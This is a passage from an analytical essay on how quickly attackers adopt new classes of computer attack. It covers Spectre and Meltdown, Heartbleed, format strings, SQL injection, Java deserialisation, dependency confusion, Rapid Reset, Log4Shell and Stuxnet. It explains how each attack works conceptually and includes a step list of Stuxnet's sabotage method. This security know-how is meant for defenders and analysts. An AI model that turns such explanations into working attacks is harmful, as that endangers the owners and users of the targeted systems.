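Programs also contain jumps whose destinations they look up while running, and processors predict those destinations too. In Spectre v2, the attacker uses a separate program on the same processor to train these predictions, so that the victim program briefly executes a fragment of its own code that the attacker has picked. For a demonstration on Windows, Kocher and colleagues found a suitable two-instruction fragment in a standard system library.

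Meltdown does not rely on the victim's code. Operating systems used to keep the memory of the kernel, their privileged core, in every program's address map, because this made switching between the two fast. They relied on the processor to stop programs from reading it. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed that Intel processors blocked this access too late. A program could request a byte of kernel memory, and before the processor raised an error, the next instructions could use that byte to look up a table entry. Timing accesses to the table then revealed the byte, as in Spectre. The kernel's map usually included most or all of the machine's physical memory, so the attacker could also read other programs' data.

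Meltdown was much easier to use than Spectre. It worked on laptops, desktops and cloud servers with Intel chips, whatever software the victim was running, although Lipp and colleagues could not get kernel data out of the AMD and ARM processors they tried. Spectre works on Intel, AMD and ARM processors, but the attacker has to tailor it to the victim's software. One change to the operating system stops Meltdown almost entirely but does not protect against Spectre.

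Randal notes that in the mid-2000s, more than a decade before anyone published an attack, Percival had examined the risks of combining speculative execution with caches and shared processors. Fogh saw the danger in 2017 but did not get an attack to work.

### The record of use

The names of the files collected in early 2018 suggested that most were harmless tests. Grooten also pointed to the lack of packing, which malware authors usually use to disguise their code. But he observed that a scan for Spectre or Meltdown code would probably miss it inside a packed file. A collection made with such a scan would therefore tend to contain tests and leave out real malware.

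A more serious exploit surfaced three years later. Voisin (2021), in *Spectre exploits in the "wild"*, analysed a program that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal, a website that checks files against many virus scanners. It was a working Spectre exploit for Linux, and there was also a Windows version. By default it targeted the file that holds the hashes (scrambled forms) of users' passwords. It ran a login command in the background to make the system load that file into memory, then located the file's contents there and read them. This took a couple of minutes on a vulnerable machine in Voisin's laboratory.

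The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online* traced the exploit to CANVAS, a toolkit that the security firm Immunity sold to people who test their clients' defences by attacking them. Immunity had announced a Spectre module for CANVAS on 1 February 2018, less than a month after the flaw became public. Cracked copies of the toolkit were circulating in private Telegram channels by October 2020, and one of them was probably the source of the February 2021 upload. The Record found no evidence that anyone had used the exploit against a real victim, and noted that a professional tester could have uploaded it.

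No confirmed use of Spectre or Meltdown against a real victim appears to be publicly known as of December 2026. The most explicit statements of this are from 2018 and 2021, but coverage of the newer variants describes only laboratory demonstrations. In an August comment on one of these variants, Intel (2026) wrote that it had not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors.

### A foothold is necessary, and the reward is only data

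To use either flaw, an attacker must already be running code on the victim's machine, so someone trying to break into a company from outside cannot start with Spectre. Grooten also expected little use because reading memory does not let an attacker run programs or open stored files.

The need for a foothold cannot be the whole explanation, because attackers regularly use other flaws that need one, such as the sandbox escapes in Google's reviews of zero-days. Browsers also routinely run strangers' code, because they run the JavaScript on the pages they open. Röttger and Janc (2021), of Google, built a web page that used Spectre to read the memory of the browser displaying it. They doubted that criminals could reuse their code without significant changes, but it worked on several processors with little or no modification.

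Cloud companies also run strangers' code, since they rent out virtual machines that share hardware. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* points out that earlier research on this setting assumed the attacker had already put malware on the host computer, which would mean the host was already compromised. VMScape, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2025, did not require this. A customer's virtual machine could use it to read memory belonging to the software that runs the virtual machines.

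Attacks that can only read memory are still useful to an intruder, because memory contains passwords and keys. According to BornCity's *Spectre Exploits for Linux and Windows found on VirusTotal*, the leaked Windows exploit could extract Kerberos tickets, which prove identity and can be used to move to other machines on a network. Password hashes are less directly useful, since the intruder still has to guess the password that produced each one.

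### How long a theft would take

Another common explanation is that these attacks are too slow and unreliable to bother with. They have become slower over the years because recent ones have to get around defences.

Many of those defences wipe or isolate the processor's stored predictions before sensitive code runs. In *TONTOU*, Trujillo and Yan showed that attackers can retrain the processor after the wipe but before its next prediction. This gap can be as short as two instructions on AMD chips, but they scheduled frequent interrupts so that some would land in it. The attack reads data at about five bytes per second, according to Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack*.

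Branch Target Reuse, also published in 2026, exploits software that generates machine code as it runs, as browsers and the Linux kernel do. When such software deletes a piece of code and puts another at the same address, the processor may still predict a jump into the old one. The researchers call this a speculative "execute-after-free", after the old use-after-free bug. Both Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* and Хакер's *Новая разновидность проблемы Spectre v2 угрожает процессорам Intel, AMD и Arm* (2026) give its speed as eight bytes per second. (TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives 5.7 kilobytes per second, about 700 times as much, and does not explain the difference.)

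The time an attack needs is the number of bytes divided by the speed. The table gives this time for 100 bytes, roughly the length of a stored password hash, and for larger amounts. A kilobyte here is 1,000 bytes.

| Attack | Published speed | 100 bytes | 1 megabyte | 1 gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown, fastest version | 503 KB/s | under 1 ms | 2 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Meltdown, most widely usable version | 123 KB/s | about 1 ms | 8 seconds | 2.3 hours |
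| Spectre, original demonstration | 10 KB/s | 0.01 seconds | 100 seconds | 28 hours |
| Google's browser demonstration | 1 KB/s | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| The same with a very coarse timer | 60 B/s | 1.7 seconds | 4.6 hours | 6 months |
| VMScape | 32 B/s | 3 seconds | 8.7 hours | 1 year |
| Branch Target Reuse | 8 B/s | 12.5 seconds | 35 hours | 4 years |
| TONTOU | 5 B/s | 20 seconds | 56 hours | 6 years |

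These speeds come from different machines under favourable conditions, so they are only a rough guide. Meltdown, for example, reads much faster when the secret is already in the cache (*A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*, 2018).

The recent variants are clearly too slow to copy a whole machine's memory, but an attacker who wants one key doesn't need to. SC Media reports that VMScape reads 32 bytes per second and could expose a disk-encryption key within 128 seconds, after reading about 4 kilobytes. The whole attack takes less than 13 minutes according to SC Media, or about 18 according to OODA Loop's *VMScape*, and most of that time is spent on preparation, such as working out where things are in memory. The demonstration of Branch Target Reuse obtained a Linux administrator's password hash in three to five minutes, depending on the processor.

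Errors also hinder these attacks, but they are manageable. VMScape reads bytes with 98.7% accuracy. If errors are independent, it reads a 32-byte key correctly with probability 0.987³², or about 66%, and the attacker can read the key again. The full attack succeeded 43% of the time. TONTOU obtained the password file in five of ten attempts of around 18 minutes each, so an attacker should expect to need a little over half an hour. Meltdown misread only 0.02% to 0.03% of bytes.

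Slowness therefore explains why nobody would use the recent variants for bulk theft, but not why nobody has been seen stealing keys with them. Meltdown does not have this limitation.

### The comparison with Heartbleed

Grooten cited Heartbleed to support his prediction. It was another flaw that let attackers read memory but do nothing else, and he wrote that it "was not exploited widely in the wild, if it even was at all".

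Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was a new instance of a very old class of flaw. It was in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use for encryption. A visitor could send a server a short message, falsely claim that it was long, and ask for it back. The server did not check the length, so it returned the message together with whatever was next to it in memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time.

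Attackers did exploit Heartbleed. A week after the disclosure, the Canada Revenue Agency announced that someone had used it to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from its systems, and the police soon charged a 19-year-old student. Mandiant described an intrusion that began the day after the disclosure. The attacker read session tokens from a company's remote-access server and used them to take over the connections of employees who had already logged in, which bypassed two-factor authentication. Later that year TrustedSec, a security firm, linked the theft of 4.5 million patients' details from the American hospital chain Community Health Systems to Heartbleed, citing someone close to the investigation. Grooten may still have been right that exploitation was not widespread.

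They also weaken the idea that attackers don't want flaws that only read memory. Heartbleed, like Spectre, could only read memory, but anyone could use it over the internet without a foothold. A single request could return as much data as Branch Target Reuse reads in more than two hours. The difference in use between the two probably has more to do with access and effort than with what the attacker gets.

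A fix for Heartbleed was available when the flaw became public, but attackers still found victims within a day. A prompt patch is not enough to prevent attacks when the flaw is easy to exploit and many servers have not yet been updated.

### Easier routes to the same result

Attackers who already have a foothold usually want administrator rights, and there are easier ways to get them than Spectre, as Voisin told SecurityWeek in *Should You Be Concerned About the Recently Leaked Spectre Exploits?*. His example was Baron Samedit, a buffer overflow in sudo, the standard Linux program for running commands as an administrator. An exploit for it gives the attacker full control directly, without having to measure timings or crack a password hash.

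The leaked Spectre exploit was much less convenient. Lipp told SecurityWeek that it needed an older Linux kernel and a machine with a particular processor protection switched off. He also thought attackers could have written something similar from researchers' published examples, so the leak made little difference. If he is right, capable attackers had the means for three years and apparently chose other methods.

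This is the best explanation for the lack of Spectre attacks on ordinary computers, and it may also explain why attackers have rarely used Rowhammer, a much-studied attack that flips bits in memory chips. The explanation is weaker for the cloud, because separation between customers is the cloud company's main product and the company defends it strongly. A customer who wants to read another customer's memory may therefore have no easy alternative.

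### How much the silence proves

Attackers may also have used these attacks, which leave nothing in ordinary logs, without anyone noticing. Three years after Immunity began offering its commercial Spectre exploit, Voisin found that no antivirus scanner on VirusTotal detected it. After he posted about it, 27 of 63 did. Lipp and colleagues and Jann Horn of Project Zero discovered Meltdown independently, so someone else could also have known about the flaws before they became public.

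If each attack had a one in a hundred chance of becoming public, fifty attacks would have about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of producing no public report. A thousand attacks would almost certainly produce at least one. On that assumption, the lack of public reports is good evidence against mass use but poor evidence against a few dozen careful operations by an intelligence agency.

One in a hundred is a guess, and there are reasons to think the chance is higher. The attacker has to get the code onto the victim's machine, which leaves ordinary traces. Criminals who used Spectre on a large scale would leave copies of their malware on many computers, and researchers would eventually find some. Heartbleed requests also left little in a web server's logs, yet intrusions came to light within weeks. In the case Mandiant described, the remote-access logs showed connections switching between an employee's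 address and the attacker's.

Ordinary criminals have therefore probably not used Spectre or Meltdown. Spies may have used them, especially against cloud servers, where the victim cannot inspect the hardware and the attacker may never touch the victim's own system.

### Low danger or a defence that worked

Meltdown had most of what an attacker could want. It was fast and accurate, and it did not depend on the victim's software. Lipp and colleagues found that it could also read other customers' data from inside containers, a cheap way to separate customers who share an operating system. Without a fix, anyone could have rented space from a budget hosting company for a few dollars and copied its other customers' memory at up to half a megabyte per second. Criminals would very likely have done so before long.

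Attackers had little time to use Meltdown. Its discoverers told vendors before they told the public, and by the time the paper appeared, Windows, Linux and Apple's systems had all implemented versions of a patch called KAISER, which removes nearly all kernel memory from programs' address maps. The patch was ready partly by luck, because researchers had already designed KAISER to hide the kernel's randomised location in memory and realised only later that it also stopped Meltdown. *Fallout* (2019) reports that all major operating systems adopted the approach and that processors resistant to Meltdown reached the consumer market soon afterwards. But KAISER did not stop a related attack called Foreshadow, which could read data even from memory outside a program's address map.

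Prompt patching does much less to explain why Spectre has almost never been seen in use. Randal judges that the common defences, even in combination, protect against only a small subset of its variants. The attacks published in 2025 and 2026 support that view, since each defeated protections already in place. Linux developers have issued fixes for VMScape and Branch Target Reuse, and AMD has supplied one for TONTOU, but Intel decided that TONTOU needed no new measures. Google's browser engineers concluded as early as 2019 that software could not reliably stop Spectre. Chrome instead puts different websites in separate processes, so a malicious page can reach fewer secrets. If patches were the main reason so little use has been observed, Spectre should have been used more than Meltdown, and there is no sign of that.

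The defences also slow computers down, whether or not anybody attacks. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) explains that after the Meltdown patch, the processor has to switch address maps whenever a program calls the kernel and again when the call returns. Programs that call the kernel constantly, such as busy servers, should therefore lose more speed than those that mostly calculate. Individual fixes can have little effect. The one for VMScape typically reduces performance by about 1%, according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*, and an Intel developer quoted in TechBeacon's *Spectre returns to haunt us* said the fix for the flaw behind the leaked exploit has very little overhead. Randal nevertheless describes the performance penalties of the older and most popular Spectre defences as prohibitive, and expects them to keep accumulating as researchers find new variants.

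The two flaws therefore have little recorded use for different reasons. Spectre supports the sceptic fairly well, since it stayed partly open for years and attackers still seem to have preferred easier methods. Meltdown is much weaker evidence for the sceptic, because its low use probably owes a lot to an urgent and expensive repair. It had no recorded victims when it became public, so a defender who worked only on the kinds of attack that appear in breach reports would have had no reason to make that repair.

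## New classes that were exploited widely soon after discovery

Attackers started using some other new classes within weeks, and they used one in record-breaking attacks before anyone had published it. These cases are the best evidence against the claim that attackers rarely use new classes. But few are clear examples, because people knew about most of these classes in some form before their usual discovery date.

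### Format strings

Programs written in C often print text with a function called printf, whose first argument is a template containing codes that tell the function what to do. The code %x prints the next value in memory, and %n writes the number of characters printed so far to an address in memory. Programmers should supply a fixed template and have printf insert the user's text into it, but hasty ones pass the user's text as the template itself. This works for ordinary text, but an attacker who types in percent codes may be able to read the program's memory and then write a chosen number to a chosen address, which is usually enough to take over the program.

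Format string attacks corrupt memory, as buffer overflows do, so they are a new class only on a fairly narrow definition. But they do count as new by the test of whether existing assurances covered them, because those assurances did not. The standard protection against buffer overflows is to check the length of the user's text, which does not stop a format string attack because the attacker's text can fit within the buffer.

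Bowman (2000) wrote in *Format string attacks* that people had theorised about these attacks for many years before any appeared, around mid-2000. *Hack Proofing Your Network, Second Edition*, a security handbook, dates the class's public arrival to 23 June 2000, when somebody posted an exploit for WU-FTPD, a popular file-transfer server, to a mailing list. The exploit gave full control of tens of thousands of machines without a password. Programmers then looked for the same mistake in their own code and found it in many programs.

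By 15 September, twelve weeks after the posting, intruders had automated the attack. CERT/CC's *Widespread Exploitation of rpc.statd and wu-ftpd Vulnerabilities* (2000) describes scripts that scanned large blocks of the internet and broke in through the WU-FTPD flaw or a similar one in another Linux service. It also reports one incident in which intruders had assembled more than 560 machines at 220 sites into a network for flooding other computers with traffic.

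Ramen, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), followed in January 2001. CERT/CC's *Widespread Compromises via "ramen" Toolkit* (2001) describes it as a set of publicly available scripts that exploited format-string flaws in three common programs. Ramen copied itself to each machine it broke into and scanned for more from there. CERT/CC later wrote that it had received several reports of Ramen break-ins every day for months. Dell's *Adore Worm* (2001) reports that two more worms in the same family, Lion and Adore, had appeared by April.

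### SQL injection

Suppose a website looks up names by phone number. It builds a database command by taking "find the entry where the number equals" and adding whatever the visitor types. A visitor who types a number followed by a second command can make the database run both. (Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a chatbot reads, also turns data into commands.)

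The hacker rain.forest.puppy described this attack in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (1998), published in the magazine *Phrack* on Christmas Day. The article explained the attack with a phone directory like this one and told programmers how to prevent it. A colleague had already reported the problem to Microsoft, which replied that it was not a problem. Just over a year later, rain.forest.puppy's *How I hacked PacketStorm* (2000) demonstrated an attack on one piece of forum software.

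The large automated SQL injection attacks came nine years after the *Phrack* article. In January 2008 an attack compromised more than 70,000 websites (SC Media, *Mass SQL injection attack compromises 70,000 websites*, 2008). In April another put malicious code on more than half a million web pages, including some at the United Nations and the British government (Virus Bulletin, *Mass attack infects over half a million web pages*, 2008). The number of sites is uncertain. In *Hundreds of thousands of SQL injections*, SANS Internet Storm Center reports a search that returned 226,000 results but warns that many came from the same sites. Folkerts (2009), in *Incident Handlers Guide to SQL Injection Worms*, puts the peak at many hundreds of thousands of sites but calls the news coverage grossly exaggerated.

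Criminals had been using SQL injection against chosen targets for years before they automated it. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged, in a complaint announced in 2006, that a hacker had used it in September 2004 to break into the network of the payment processor CardSystems and steal card data.

Microsoft's *SQL Injection Attack* (2008) explains that earlier attackers had needed to know the structure of each site's database, whereas the new attack could work on almost any vulnerable page written with Microsoft's ASP technology, whatever the structure of its database. Attackers also had a tool that found vulnerable sites through search engines. Prince's *Botnet Installs SQL Injection Tool* (2008) reports that in May, researchers saw the operators of Asprox, a network of hijacked computers that had previously sent phishing emails, install such a tool across the network.

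### Java deserialisation

When Java deserialises data, it turns the data back into a working object and runs a routine belonging to that kind of object. An attacker can nest ordinary objects so that rebuilding the outermost one sets off a chain of these routines, the last of which runs the attacker's command. The targeted program only needs to have the right kinds of object available, even if they are in a library it never uses.

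Researchers had published a few such flaws before 2015. That January, Gabriel Lawrence and Chris Frohoff presented a chain that used Commons Collections, a widely used Java library, and released a tool that generated the malicious data, but almost nobody reacted. On 6 November, *What Do WebLogic, WebSphere, JBoss, Jenkins, OpenNMS, and Your Application Have in Common?* (breenmachine, 2015) gave working exploits for the latest versions of those five products. Its writer, Stephen Breen of FoxGlove Security, pointed out that the original code had been public for over nine months and that none of the five had been patched. Oracle, which makes WebLogic, promised patches four days later, according to Tenable (2016).

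A year later, on 25 November 2016, ransomware hit San Francisco's public transport agency and put ticket machines out of service. The attacker demanded about $73,000, which the agency did not pay. A researcher then broke into the attacker's email by guessing the answer to his security question, and passed what he found to KrebsOnSecurity (2016). The emails contained login details for a server the attacker had used to scan the internet for victims. An expert who examined the server's files found that the exploit he used most was one for WebLogic deserialisation. He had extorted at least $140,000 since August, mostly from American manufacturing and construction firms, and had sent one paying victim a link to Oracle's patch from November 2015. *Muni system hacker hit others by scanning for year-old Java vulnerability* (l33tdawg, 2016) relays evidence that he found the transport agency through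 a scan and had not deliberately targeted it.

An earlier ransomware campaign, SamSam, seems to have relied mainly on older weaknesses, though it is easily mistaken for the first criminal use of this class. It hit hospitals in early 2016 through servers running JBoss, one of Breen's five products. The FBI (2016) found that in at least two cases the attackers had used JexBoss, a tool that came to include deserialisation exploits. But Red Hat (2016), which makes JBoss, identified the main flaw as one from 2010 and attributed most of the break-ins to management consoles that owners had left unsecured. Six of the seven JBoss flaws on the FBI's list have numbers from 2010 to 2013.

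### Dependency confusion

Most software depends on packages of other people's code, which programmers' tools download automatically. Companies also keep their own packages in private repositories. Alex Birsan realised that if an outsider uploads a package to a public repository under the same name as a company's internal one, the company's tools may download the outsider's version. Willison (2021) notes that one option in Python's standard installer checks both repositories and takes whichever package has the higher version number. With that option, an attacker only has to learn the internal package's name and upload a package with the same name and a higher version number.

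Birsan published his account of dependency confusion in February 2021, after testing the attack on Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies and collecting over $130,000 in rewards. Sonatype's *Newly Identified Dependency Confusion Packages Target Amazon, Zillow, and Slack* reports that other researchers, also hoping for rewards, uploaded more than 275 copycat packages within 48 hours. By early March, malicious packages had appeared under names associated with Amazon, Zillow and Slack.

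There were far fewer attacks than packages. One person uploaded nearly 5,000 harmless packages as a warning, according to Sonatype's *PyPI and npm Flooded With Over 5,000 Dependency Confusion Copycats*. The Daily Swig's *Tactic gathers pace as malicious packages proliferate* counts more than 8,000 packages in total, and says that many tried to steal files of hashed passwords or users' command histories. But a news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation says it was unclear whether the packages aimed at Amazon, Slack, Lyft and Zillow ever ran inside those companies.

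A clearer case occurred in December 2022, when somebody uploaded a package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For several days, people who installed PyTorch's test version on Linux received this package instead of the real component, and it collected files from their machines. Attackers still use the method. Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) describes a campaign from May 2026 whose packages imitated real companies' internal names and gathered information about the machines that installed them.

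### Rapid Reset

HTTP/2 is a protocol that lets a browser fetch many parts of a web page over one connection. Servers limit how many requests a visitor can have open at once, typically to about 100. A browser can cancel a request, for instance when the user leaves the page, and a cancelled request no longer counts towards the limit. In August 2023, attackers began repeatedly sending requests and immediately cancelling them. This kept them under the limit, even though the server had already started work on every request.

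Google, Cloudflare and Amazon jointly described the attack on 10 October 2023, about six weeks after it began. The largest attack Google saw peaked at 398 million requests per second, compared with its previous record of 46 million. The largest Cloudflare saw peaked at 201 million and came from a network of only about 20,000 machines.

Rapid Reset counts as a new class of attack only if classes are defined narrowly. Flooding a server until it fails is a very old kind of attack, and in 2019 a Netflix engineer published a related HTTP/2 attack that made servers send the cancellations themselves. But Rapid Reset did get around the limit on open requests, which operators relied on to stop a single connection from overloading a server.

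### Log4Shell, an old technique in a new place

Log4j is a Java library that programs use to keep logs. If a message contained text in a certain format, Log4j replaced that text with the result of a lookup, and one kind of lookup could load code from another server. Programs often log text that strangers send them, such as usernames and search terms, so an attacker could take over a server by typing a short piece of text into a field that the program logged.

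The flaw became public on 9 December 2021, and mass attacks began almost at once. The security firm Check Point counted more than 800,000 attempts to exploit it in the first 72 hours. Cloudflare later searched its records and found attempts dating from 1 December. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in July 2022 that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, though it also found that nobody had authoritative data.

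The underlying technique was over five years old. Alvaro Muñoz and Oleksandr Mirosh had shown at the Black Hat conference in 2016 that an attacker who controls the address in such a lookup can run code. Oracle had since changed Java to block the simplest version by default, but attackers could often get around this by having the lookup return a malicious serialised object, so the attack again relied on deserialisation. The Log4j flaw was new in that it let text from strangers trigger the dangerous lookup on a huge number of servers.

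Log4Shell was a new instance by the definitions used here, so the sceptic can fairly count it as another case of harm from a known class. But it also suggests that a class that has seen little use may still become dangerous. Someone reviewing the 2016 technique behind it in 2020 would have found no comparable wave of attacks and might have concluded that the technique was mainly of academic interest.

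### What the fast cases have in common

| Case | First publication | First mass use | Delay | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format strings | June 2000 (working exploit) | By September 2000 | 12 weeks or less | Hundreds of machines in one incident, then worms |
| SQL injection | December 1998 | Around January 2008 | 9 years | 70,000 sites, then over 500,000 pages |
| Java deserialisation | January 2015 (chain and tool) | By November 2016 | Up to 22 months | At least $140,000 in ransoms to one criminal |
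| Dependency confusion | February 2021 | By early March 2021 | About 3 weeks | Over 8,000 packages, mostly harmless |
| Rapid Reset | October 2023 | August 2023 | About 6 weeks before publication | 398 million requests per second |
| Log4Shell (borderline) | Technique in August 2016, flaw in December 2021 | December 2021 | 5 years from the technique, hours from the flaw | Over 800,000 attempts in three days |

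All of these attacks work over the internet without prior access to the victim, and they are reliable and easy to repeat. Format strings, deserialisation and Log4Shell give the attacker direct control of a machine, and dependency confusion runs the attacker's code inside a company. SQL injection let attackers in 2008 infect visitors to thousands of sites, and Rapid Reset let attackers take websites offline, a service people will pay for.

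The vulnerable software also tends to stay vulnerable. Breen explained that Java libraries are particularly hard to fix because every server, and every application on it, comes with its own set, so somebody has to find and replace each copy. An administrator can usually fix a flaw in OpenSSL by updating one shared copy. Log4j had the same problem as other Java libraries. Most sites hit by SQL injection in 2008 ran custom code, for which no vendor could issue a patch. Slow repair does not explain the first Rapid Reset attacks, because no patch was available yet.

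Spectre has only one of these features, slow repair. An attacker needs a foothold to use it and can only read data with it. Attackers have not used it widely, which fits the list well, but one famous failure is weak evidence for a list that was drawn up by looking at attacks that had succeeded.

SQL injection before 2008 is harder to explain. It worked remotely and reliably, it gave access to valuable data, and there was plenty of vulnerable code. By the list's criteria it should have spread within months, but it took nine years. Microsoft's account suggests that it spread slowly because each victim required too much work. An attack was easy for someone who knew the site's database, but attackers had to repeat the work for the next site. Deserialisation had a similar but shorter delay in 2015, when the exploit was public but nobody had shown which products it worked on.

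Fast adoption therefore also seems to need an exploit that works on many targets without changes and an automatic way to find those targets. Both take fairly routine engineering rather than a scientific discovery, and it is hard to predict when someone will do it. A class that has gone unused for years because this work is missing can become dangerous very quickly, with no warning from its past record. This matters for the sceptic's advice to put effort into known failures, because a defender who waits for a class to appear in breach reports may then have very little time to respond.

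### From a paper to a criminal's toolkit

Ordinary criminals mostly rely on other people's work to use new classes of attack, as they did with deserialisation. Lawrence and Frohoff's talk showed that the attack was possible, and their tool let others produce the malicious data without understanding the chain of objects behind it. Breen then used this to write exploits for particular products and explained how to find more, after which a criminal needed only a scanner and a list of addresses.

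According to CISA's *JexBoss*, the developer of the JexBoss hacking tool released it as open source in November 2014 and kept adding exploits until March 2017. The tool began as a way to test JBoss servers and grew into a general tool for attacking Java software. A user could point it at any web address to try a deserialisation attack, even through a flaw that nobody had reported. It could also scan a whole network and automatically exploit what it found. Professional testers used it to check their clients' defences, but CISA says attackers used it more. Those attackers included the SamSam gang and Chafer, an espionage group based in Iran.

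Format string attacks developed in a similar way, but faster. A public exploit appeared in June, and written guides followed, including Newsham's *Format String Attacks* (2000) and scut's *Exploiting Format String Vulnerabilities*, which collected methods for exploiting nearly every kind of format-string flaw then known. Intruders had automated scripts by September and a worm by January.

Widespread exploitation appears to depend more on automation than on publication. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) examined CERT/CC's incident records for three flaws and concluded that widespread break-ins followed the release of scripts that automated an attack, rather than disclosure alone. Patches had generally been available for some time by then. Widespread SQL injection attacks also followed automation.

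However, attackers may not use a polished tool even when one is available. The commercial Spectre module came out much sooner after publication than Breen's exploits did, yet nobody is known to have used it on a real victim.

### Measurements of the delay

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) searched records from 11 million Windows computers for malicious files that exploited individual flaws before those flaws were made public. It found 18 of these flaws, known as zero-days, including 11 that nobody had previously recognised as zero-days. The attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of eight months. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, which suggests that publication spreads the use of a flaw from a few careful attackers to a great many less careful ones.

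Rapid7, a security firm, selected 50 notable vulnerabilities for its report on 2022 and found that attackers had exploited 56% of them within a week of disclosure. The median delay was one day. Rapid7 chose vulnerabilities that defenders had reason to worry about, so attackers would take much longer to exploit a typical one, if they exploited it at all.

Mandiant has published the longest series on the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation. The average fell from 63 days for 2018–2019 to 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, 32 days for 2021–2022, five days for 2023 and minus seven days for 2025 (mentioned earlier).

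These averages change a lot depending on which vulnerabilities are counted. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) reports that Mandiant left 15 outliers out of its calculation for 2023. Including them would have raised the average from five days to 47. The average also depends heavily on how many zero-days defenders happened to catch, because 97 of the 138 exploited vulnerabilities in that year's sample were zero-days. The other 41 were n-days, which are better evidence of how fast attackers react to a patch. Attackers exploited 12% of them within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month.

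Exploitation is probably getting faster, since defenders also often complain about how quickly attackers exploit newly patched flaws, and AI systems can now help build exploits from patches. But not every measure shows acceleration. VulnCheck's figure for the share of flaws exploited by the day of their CVE entry fell in the first half of 2026.

None of these studies measures how long attackers take to exploit a new class. Nearly all the flaws in them belong to familiar classes, for which attackers already have tools and experience. The delay can be much longer when counted from the discovery of the technique than from the disclosure of the flaw. For Log4Shell, it was five years from the first and hours from the second. If time-to-exploit figures keep falling, that will mostly be because attackers have become better at exploiting old classes at scale.

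### Which classes people remember

The six cases in the table are there because attackers used them. If researchers publish a class and everyone ignores it, people don't recognise its name five years later. Even SQL injection became famous only because of mass attacks. The Pwnie Awards, a yearly prize given by security researchers, listed it after the 2008 wave of attacks, with a note that rain.forest.puppy had discovered it in 1998.

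The table can therefore refute the claim that attackers never take up new classes quickly, but it doesn't show how often they do. Suppose attackers quickly adopted five new classes over this period. The list of famous cases would look the same whether researchers had described 20 new classes or 500. Five out of 20 would be a quarter, which would be alarming. If there were 500, a new class would have only a 1% chance of rapid use, and the sceptic would be nearly right.

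A fair estimate would start with a list made before the outcomes were known. PortSwigger, a company that makes tools for testing websites, has researchers nominate and vote on the best new web hacking techniques each year. One could take every nominee from a year such as 2017 and count those that attackers used within two years. This sample would include techniques that attackers didn't use, though the result would depend on how many nominees count as new classes rather than refinements.

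Selection can also hide early exploitation. Defenders noticed Rapid Reset because 398 million requests per second is hard to miss, and because the victims were companies with the staff to work out what was happening. If attackers used an unpublished class just as early to copy files quietly, it could easily have gone unrecorded, and it would be missing from the table until someone else discovered it.

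## New techniques in state and spyware operations

Intelligence agencies and the companies that sell spyware to governments are the attackers best placed to use an unpublished technique quietly. They can put specialists to work on one target for years, and exposure can ruin an operation that took years to prepare. If any attackers regularly use something other than old flaws, these groups should. Researchers have analyzed a few of their operations in enough detail to separate the new parts from the ordinary ones.

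### Stuxnet: ordinary entry, new sabotage

Stuxnet was malware written to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. A Belarusian antivirus company reported it in June 2010. It became famous partly for exploiting four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not patched, but Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* shows that other malware had used one of them in November 2008 and that a security magazine had published details of another in April 2009. Stuxnet also used a Windows flaw from 2008, a default password in Siemens software and signing certificates stolen from two companies.

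The new part of the attack began once the malware reached the computers engineers used to program the plant's controllers, the small industrial computers that operate valves and motors. Iran's centrifuges broke so often that the plant had a protection system, which isolated failing machines and released excess gas through exhaust valves. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) and *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) reconstruct how the first version of the malware used this system to attack the plant.

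1. The code waits, for about a month if necessary, until the plant is running steadily.
2. It records 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replays them in a loop, so that the control room's screens and alarms show nothing wrong.
3. It closes the valves through which gas leaves the centrifuges, while more gas keeps flowing in.
4. It keeps the exhaust valves shut. Langner thinks it did this by changing the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that any pressure would read as normal.
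5. It stops before the pressure destroys hundreds of centrifuges at once.

Langner infers from the last step that the attackers wanted the rotors to wear out early, because destroying many at once would have led Iranian engineers to the cause. He also cautions that the damage is unclear, since the problems at Natanz in 2009 could have had other causes.

Stuxnet can reasonably be called a new class of sabotage, although it got in by mostly familiar means. Feeding a victim false data is an old trick, but no earlier attack was known to have done it inside an industrial controller to break machinery. Symantec called the code that hid there the first rootkit (software that conceals an attacker's presence) for such a device. The plant's existing safeguards did not cover this, because the operators' readings and alarms depended on the controllers that the attackers had altered. Langner complains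 that the usual advice after Stuxnet, to isolate networks, run antivirus software and install patches, shows a failure to understand how the attack worked.

The first version of Stuxnet, circulating by November 2007, used none of the Windows flaws and spread only through infected project files for Siemens's engineering software. The attackers added the exploits in 2009, perhaps because, Langner suggests, they could no longer get an infected file to the right people. The exploits made Stuxnet much easier to recognise as malware. By 2009 the attackers had also switched to a cruder attack, which ran the rotors a third too fast for fifteen minutes and, about a month later, slowed them almost to a stop, without replaying any recorded readings.

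### New methods against known weaknesses

Flame was spying malware that investigators found in May 2012, mostly on computers in Iran. It spread by intercepting connections to Windows Update from other computers on the same network and sending those computers a false update. Windows accepts only updates with a valid signature, so the attackers had to forge one.

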